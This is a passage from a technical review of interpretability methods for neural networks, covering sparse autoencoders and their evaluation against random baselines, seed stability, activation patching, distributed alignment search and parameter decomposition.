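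Many of the resulting elements responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't explain them in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. The test was informal, since it relied on the researchers' own interpretations.

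Their other argument uses the network's output, which plays no part in the autoencoder's training. If an element's effect on the predictions fits the contexts in which it is active, the fit must come from the network. For example, the DNA element raises the probability of tokens such as AGT and GCC, and setting it to zero makes the network worse at predicting DNA. When the researchers held elements at a high value, the network generated text that matched the researchers' interpretations of those elements.

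In a test of more dictionary elements, the language model Claude read an explanation of when each element was active and judged whether particular tokens were among those the element made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for dictionary elements and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the network uses directions like these, but weaker evidence that it divides its activations the way the dictionary does. An element that only partly overlaps with a direction the network uses would have similar effects. The dictionary was also incomplete, since replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions.

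### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on larger networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions of itself. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the other weights. The third was the model before any training. They also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so repeated occurrences of a word no longer shared an embedding.

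For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen elements. It then received texts with some tokens highlighted and used the explanations to classify the highlighting as correct or incorrect. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the version with noise stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'.

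The random versions of the smallest models still had clearly lower scores, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each element's activity was spread over different tokens. An element active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, so elements in later layers depended less on particular tokens. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and didn't increase with depth.

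One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* thought single-token elements explained the similar scores. A language model can easily write and apply an explanation such as "active on the word 'nature'", so a dictionary full of such elements will score well even if the network has learned nothing. The commenter pointed out that all three examples from random networks in the study's appendix were of this kind. The commenter had also found an element in a trained network that tracked a token's position, and said that no random network would have one. This is less convincing, because a random network that receives position as part of its input could pass that information on.

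The entropy results support this reply, but the reply also makes the scores of trained networks less informative. In an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the elements. A minority of elements didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and this minority showed more interesting semantic behaviour. An average over randomly chosen elements therefore mostly reflects those that a single token can activate, which reveal the least about what the network has learned.

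A random network can pass on sparse structure because multiplying by a matrix preserves it. If the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, a layer with random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The sparse variables are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even add to the apparent sparsity. An autoencoder could reconstruct word vectors better, at the same sparsity, after they had passed through a random two-layer network. The same happened with Gaussian noise, so the architecture may account for some of the effect. Heap and colleagues don't know which explanation matters more for the transformers.

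Language may be a special case because many of its meaningful units are rare. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where Adam Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as the knight fork, aren't necessarily rare.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with a fixed number of active elements approximately infers the topics in a topic model, which is a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of a few topics. Each topic corresponds to one direction. The derivation does not require a network to use the topics.

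### Recovery when the true directions are known

The synthetic test from Conjecture, in which autoencoders recovered nearly all the true directions, used only twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the test harder by placing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 elements and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true numbers, which nobody knows for a real network. They counted a direction as recovered if some element had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

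One study compared TopK and JumpReLU with two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active elements can vary between inputs. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
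| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the directions had unequal frequencies, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the common directions. The most common directions were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most frequent 8% accounted for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the directions. This matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare variable, though it may not matter to someone who wants a broad description of a network.

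In the other version, every direction was equally common, so frequency can't explain the failures. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance there while learning almost no correct directions. The task is hard. By a rule of thumb from simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, identifying 20 active variables out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, even with the right dictionary. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to learn the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active elements for every input leaves an autoencoder less room for alternative solutions.

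### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by limiting what parts of an autoencoder could learn. In a frozen decoder, each element keeps its random initial direction. In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when an element is active stay random, and only its threshold and direction can change. In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction.

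They trained these versions and ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 elements each. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12.

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single element as a probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
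| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test copies the values of selected elements from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes other facts about Paris correctly, such as the language people speak there. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each element and used it to predict which texts would activate that element. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

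The interpretability score depends only on when an element is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has an ordinary trained encoder. The near tie therefore shows that the score is very weak evidence that an element's direction is right. Freezing the encoder tests the score more directly, and the results were much worse, with only about 30% of elements scoring above 0.7. It is still surprising that so many random projections, given a suitable threshold, pick out texts that can be predicted from a short description.

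The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any initial direction, but an element can carry information about a direction without matching it. A vector of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its initial direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can point that component in almost any direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a chosen target reflects substantial learning.

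The causal editing scores average success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen baseline explained none of the variance and scored 0.485, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.527. Both scores are so close to 0.5 that the near tie between them is uninformative.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better as probes in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Training therefore improves the dictionaries, but by much less than their high scores suggest. The researchers describe their results as a critique of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend reporting how far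 any new design outperforms the frozen baselines on each score.

### Different seeds

If a network had a single set of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired each element of one dictionary with a different element of the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A pair counted as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

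By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 elements each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their elements. Autoencoders with 131,000 elements, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active elements reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries reported over 90% overlap. TopK was the best design in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee stable results on a real network.

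Some of the unshared elements had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network had no such feature.

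Some autoencoder elements seem to appear in nearly every training run, while others hardly ever appear twice. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the elements in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each run instead found a random sample from a larger set of true features, so that every element had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each other run, only about 1% would lack one in all eight.

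The network and the text were the same in every run, so the differences between runs must come from the method. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the autoencoder's loss, which has many local minima. Even an element that appears in every run could reflect a regularity in the text that the network doesn't use.

### Different training text

The choice of text affects which elements an autoencoder learns. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe an autoencoder trained on news headlines, whose elements included ones for cats, climate change and the film industry. Another, trained on speeches in the United States Congress, had elements for postal reform, the national debt and North Dakota. These elements describe the collections well, which is useful to someone studying headlines or speeches. The dependence on text is a limitation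 when studying a network, because an autoencoder may lack an element for a concept only because that concept was rare in the training text.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on a narrow collection of text with ones trained on a broad collection, both on GPT-2 Small. The network's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had identified which variables the network uses for this task, including the two names and their order.

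The reference dictionary was built from labelled sentences. Its direction for "Mary" as the recipient is the average activation over sentences where she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Some autoencoders were then trained on sentences of this kind and others on general web text. Both kinds had interpretable elements for the task. Some of those trained on the task's sentences could also be used to change the encoded names about as effectively as the reference dictionary.

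This is one of the more encouraging results, because the comparison used variables that the network was already known to compute with. But training an autoencoder on a single kind of sentence is much easier than training one to cover a whole language model. Makelov and colleagues also found, and reproduced in toy models, that autoencoders tended to learn features with large magnitudes and to split what seemed to be one concept into many elements. The first tendency could cause autoencoders to miss variables that a network encodes weakly but still uses, like the hard answer in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

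### New combinations of familiar variables

An element can look correct on ordinary text because two variables nearly always occur together in it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested for this by withholding some combinations from the training data. Their simplest example has three latent variables, two of which are active at a time. The training data contains the first with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A classifier must predict whether the first variable exceeds 0.5. Since the first variable never occurs without the second during training, the classifier can do well by relying partly on elements that track the second, but it then fails when the first appears with the third.

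The researchers ran simulations with 50 to 10,000 latent variables. At every size, a sparse coding algorithm that used the true dictionary and searched for the best activations for each input separately gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, so the information was always available. Autoencoders did much worse, and more training data did not close the gap.

The fault could have been in the encoder or the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search algorithm, which made little difference. The learned directions were substantially wrong, and a stronger search could not correct them.

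Classical dictionary learning, in the style of Olshausen and Field, worked better on small problems. With up to 500 variables, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. At 10,000 variables, its estimates correlated with the true variables at only about 0.3, so learning a large dictionary is evidently hard for other methods too.

On real activations, the researchers could test the methods only on familiar kinds of text. Averaged over eight classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, probes reached 95.8% accuracy on the classical dictionary's output, 95.6% on the raw activations, and 94.6% on a TopK autoencoder's output. The colour-and-shape example suggests that the autoencoders of real language models may also fail on withheld combinations of concepts, but no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, so it remains unknown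 how badly they fail.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing two uses, and many of the disappointing results concern only one of them, working with concepts that a researcher has already specified. For example, Kantamneni and others tested 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that probes on autoencoder elements did no better than probes on the original activations. Wu and others found that prompting and fine-tuning steered a model towards a chosen concept better than an autoencoder did. After these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoder research lower priority.

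Peng and colleagues expected the first result, because a reconstruction contains less information than the activations it approximates. They think autoencoders are more useful when a researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. Movva and others trained an autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, picked out elements that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or simply prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

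A researcher can check such a hypothesis without the autoencoder. For example, after using an element to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test whether it holds. If the element missed half of the protest headlines, they can find the rest from the labels. Unreliable individual elements are therefore much less of a problem here than in steering or detection, which depend on the element itself.

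This is a persuasive defence for research on text, where it doesn't matter whether any network uses the concept, but research on networks needs more than labels. In another of Peng and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, elements for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Confirming the plan still required interventions. Later checks can catch false discoveries, but they can't reveal concepts that the autoencoder missed, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that any single run misses many.

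### One true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues question whether seed dependence and similar findings are a problem. Larger dictionaries often split one element into several more specific ones. Researchers tend to take this as a sign that they have not yet found the network's real features, but Williams and colleagues argue that this assumes a unique decomposition exists. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion, describing an autoencoder's elements as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what a network uses.

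Two different dictionaries for the same network can both be right. One may have an element for legal citations where the other has separate elements for countries and courts, and both may help to explain the network. Which dictionary is better can also depend on the purpose, since a coarse one may be better for an overview and a fine one for changing a single fact.

Some dictionaries are still unacceptable under pluralism. A dictionary that leads to wrong predictions about new combinations fails by Williams and colleagues' own standard, whatever its elements look like. The network also limits the choice. In the earlier example of prizes and school admissions, both pairs of abilities describe the activations equally well, but each network's later layers use only one pair.

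## How to test whether a network computes with a variable

Analyzing the activations alone cannot show which pair of abilities the prize network or the school network uses. To find out, a researcher has to change the input, a direction in the activations, or the value of one supposed variable, and check whether the output responds as the hypothesis predicts. Changing the input rules out the fewest alternative explanations, and changing the value of a supposed variable rules out the most.

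### Inputs that separate a variable from its proxy

A probe for a latent variable, such as whether a statement is true, can score 95% on a layer that holds only a proxy, such as whether the statement is commonly believed, as long as the two agree in 95% of the examples. On new data in which the two are independent and each is present half the time, the probe's score falls to 50%.

The score may have fallen because the layer lacks the latent variable, or because the layer holds both the latent variable and the proxy, and the probe learned the proxy because it was easier to read. Training another probe on the independent data can show which is true, since a high score would mean that the layer holds the latent variable.

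The same data can test the network without a probe. If the output follows the proxy whenever the proxy and the latent variable disagree, as ResNet-50 mostly followed texture on the repainted animals, then the latent variable doesn't determine the output in those cases. If the output follows the latent variable instead, the proxy can't explain the output, but another correlate that nobody varied still could.

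If two variables, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the available text, a method that learns from those changes can recover only a combination of them. Joshi and colleagues, who give this example, compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Researchers can often write the missing combinations themselves, such as a furious review of a gardening book, although very unusual inputs may make a network behave in unusual ways.

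### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation removes part of the activations. If v is a direction of length 1, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If the activations are (2, 1) and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), the projection onto v is 2. Subtracting 2v gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. A common variant sets the projection to its average over many inputs instead, because the network may never produce a projection of zero.

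If ablating a direction harms only the outputs that depend on the variable, later layers must be using something along that direction. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component stops working.

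Steering adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, and checks whether the output moves the expected way. The best direction for steering is often not the best one for reading. Suppose a layer stores two quantities, f₁ and f₂, along directions that are not at right angles:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Adding d₁ raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ alone, so d₁ is the right direction for changing f₁. But the projection onto d₁ is f₁ + 0.6f₂, which mixes the two. To read f₁ by itself, a probe needs the vector w = (1, −0.75), because w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = 0. Anyone who steers by adding w raises f₁ by 1.56 and also lowers f₂ by 0.94. A perfect probe can therefore supply a poor steering direction, which may explain some of the cases Joshi and colleagues cite, in which accurate probes failed to give reliable control. (The belief probe that relied on a component with almost no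 variance failed for a related reason.)

Successful steering doesn't show that the researcher has named the variable correctly. Suppose adding a direction changes a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". A variable for species would do this, but so would one for fur texture or one that only favours the label "dog". In a language model, further questions can rule out a variable that only favours the label. If the direction represents species, adding it should also change the model's answers about whether the animal barks and what its young are called. To rule out a correlate of species, such as fur texture, the researcher still needs inputs in which the correlate doesn't match the species. Steering with emotion vectors has the same problem.

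### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces the supposed variable's value with its value from a run on a source input, and checks whether the output is the one the hypothesis requires.

For example, a small network adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes two pairs of symbols, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), where each symbol is 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Its four hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Later layers add the first two values, add the last two, and answer "yes" if the sums are equal. The hypothesis is that neurons 1 and 2 together represent whether the first pair matches.

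| Run | Input | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base with neurons 1 and 2 from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |

After the copy, the first pair should count as different, as it does in the source. The second pair, which comes from the base, is also different, so the hypothesis predicts "yes". Neither original run produced that answer, so a "yes" can't just be the source's answer carried over.

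The test can also reject a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that neurons 1 and 2 store the first symbol. If they did, copying their values from the source input 0, 0, 1, 1 would change the base's first symbol to 0. Both of the base's pairs would then be different, and the output would be "yes". But both neurons are 0 in the source run, as they already were in the base, so the copy changes nothing and the output stays "no".

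An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs of runs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Finding the subspace by training

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own set of neurons. When Geiger and others looked for the pair-matching algorithm in a network trained on this kind of task, they couldn't find it in any set of neurons, but they did find it after rotating a layer's activation space. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation.

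The researcher first writes down the algorithm and chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the base and source activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's answers. With a single direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

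h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

Such a search can find a direction with the desired effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction, and Makelov and colleagues explain how. The patch has an effect only if the projection onto v differs between the two runs and changing the activations along v affects the output. But v can be a combination of two directions that each have only one of these properties.

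Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first neuron varies but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect it but is always zero, and the third carries x. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that a successful transfer of x would give, but the change came through the second neuron, which is zero in every normal run.

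The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and then in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

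| Location | Learned direction | Without the part that the next weights ignore | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the block of neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Replacing all the block's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. But in the residual stream, the three figures were close together. The learned direction there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects which name the later attention heads attend to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

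### The dispute over the silent pathway

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions and regard them as facts about distributed representations. They point out that the third neuron in the copying network fails the same check, even though everyone considers it the right answer. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights map to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

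But that calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output then reaches 5 again. The same happens with the misleading diagonal, because in a network with one output, the remaining part must point along the output weights. The copying network is therefore too small for this check to favour either side. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the roles of its directions are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange them. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

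Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is just a failed search, because the patch in the block of neurons flipped only 4.2% of the predictions and they routinely see much higher accuracy, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in preference important even without many flips, because several components may contribute to the prediction. Their comparison with the whole block is harder to dismiss, because replacing all the block's activations should have had some effect in the right direction if the block normally carried the order of the names to later layers.

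*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general standard. Copying an entire state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits at that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a state is divided into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

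In the copying network, when x changes from 1 to 5, the misleading diagonal contributes +4 to the output, the other diagonal (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third neuron contributes +4, which sum exactly to the total change of 4. Optimizing for the largest effect would select none of these directions, because the most effective direction moves the output from 1 to about 9.3, although replacing the whole state moves it only to 5.

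The excess is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of a whole replacement. They conclude that a larger effect is not in itself stronger evidence. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a slight excess (140.7% against 123.6%).

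### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS can isolate a variable only if a rotation is enough to do so. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, and some variables may need one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without any restriction on the map and under a few conditions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, so the test can no longer fail. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit.

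Roughly, every input has its own activations, so an unrestricted map can use them as a label for the input. It can then turn each patched combination back into some state for which the network happens to give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Such maps can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models for the task of choosing between two names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, and aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had not learned the task. With a linear map, accuracy approached 100% only for a model that had learned the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

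The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. A held-out set that only recombines familiar names is therefore too easy a test, and a map that worked on unfamiliar names would be much better evidence. It is also useful to compare the results with those from an untrained network, for the same reason that control tasks are useful with probes.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network, in principle, and that the network therefore counts as implementing the algorithm. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child has learned a general rule for comparing pairs of shapes and faces, it should also work for pairs of arrows. A map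 that recognises each familiar input separately gives no basis for predicting what happens with arrows. As evidence that simpler maps can do better, the paper cites a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task.

This answers the worry about explanation but gives researchers no rule for choosing the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some balance between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They think researchers will have to decide case by case.

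### Evidence to match the claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that many findings in interpretability fail to generalise because the claims are broader than the tests behind them. They distinguish claims about associations, claims about the average effects of an intervention, and claims about what would have happened in one particular run. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before. Suppose a jailbreak has made a model comply with a harmful request, and a researcher wants to know which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer for that prompt may not apply to other prompts.

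They recommend stating in advance the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions the claim covers, and the alternative explanations the evidence could not distinguish. By this standard, few experiments on large models would support the general claims in their titles. Narrow results are still useful, since someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour on one kind of prompt may need nothing broader.

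### Using later computation to find the variables

All these tests start with a variable that someone already suspects the network uses. Other methods use the network's later computation to find candidate variables, so they are less likely to pick out structure that has no effect.

The simplest example is the gradient of an output with respect to a layer's activations, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation. For the three-neuron approximation of x², the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every input. This is exactly the direction the output depends on, whereas the direction found by principal component analysis of the activations was 37° off. If the output then passes through another function, the gradient's length varies, but it still points along the same line. However, a gradient describes only small changes. If a neuron in the next layer is well below its activation threshold,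 the gradient through it is zero, even though a larger change would activate it.

A transcoder is a dictionary whose training takes into account how a block of the network uses its input. Each element reads along one direction in the block's input and writes along another in its output, and the elements are trained to reproduce what the block computes. Detecting a pattern doesn't improve an element's training score unless the pattern helps predict the block's output. However, unused structure that the block passes along, like the rotated parabola, can still get elements of its own.

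Parameter decomposition goes further and divides the weights themselves. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, so that Wh ≈ Σ (v_c·h)u_c.

Each part reads one number from the activations, v_c·h, and writes it along u_c. There are many ways to divide a matrix like this, so the method looks for a division in which only a few parts matter for any given input. An early version from Apollo Research mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) later tested the parts by weakening them at random.

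Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced much of the random testing with an adversary. A separate network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. The adversary then searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts that damages the output most when weakened. Ordinary ablation can miss two parts that push the output in opposite directions, because removing both may change nothing, although removing either one would. The adversary can remove just one, so the method has to treat both as necessary.

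Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 were needed at a typical token. When the unnecessary parts were weakened at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached about 27% of the way through its training. The adversary did more harm. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of the parts called unnecessary therefore do affect the predictions, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

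With the same number of active parts, the decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, but the transcoders then did worse on objectives they were not trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the parts to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a participant noted that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are active on nearly every token or always active together.

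It is also difficult to apply to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) introduced ASPD, a method that learns a sparse dictionary of activations along with the parts of a weight matrix. Each dictionary element switches one part on or off. They compared ASPD with the adversarial method (VPD) and with a transcoder treated as a kind of weight decomposition. To score interpretability, they had a language model pick the odd one out of five examples, so guessing gives 0.20. To test editing, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts.

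| Method | Interpretability, Gemma-2-2B | Interpretability, Qwen-3-8B | Editing, Qwen-3-8B (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

Cao and colleagues credit the combination of two design choices. Tying each part of the matrix to a feature of the activations narrows down the ways to divide the matrix. ASPD is also trained to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, while VPD is trained on changes in the model's final output, which in a deep network is many layers away. This local training signal isn't enough by itself, since adding it to VPD raised the interpretability score only to 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.24 on Qwen-3-8B. Training on the matrix's own output also gives up some of the original aim, because a part can help reproduce that output even if no later layer uses what the part writes. Each part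 therefore again needs an intervention to show that it matters.

Cao and colleagues carried out such an intervention in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices and found parts that matched known steps of the computation, such as detecting a repeated name. One attention head normally helps later heads avoid the repeated name. When they removed just two parts from that head's weights, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

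## Concepts in the text and states of the model itself

Interventions can show that a language model uses a direction labelled "fear" in its computation without showing whose fear the direction stands for. Suppose a user writes, "My sister is terrified of flying, but I love it. How can I help her?" The word "terrified" is an input property. The sister's fear and the user's enjoyment are latent variables, since both helped to produce the message. Something in the model also sets the tone of its own reply, perhaps a reassuring one. A vector that is active on this message could stand for any of these, because a language model both reads text about people and writes as a speaker.

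### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

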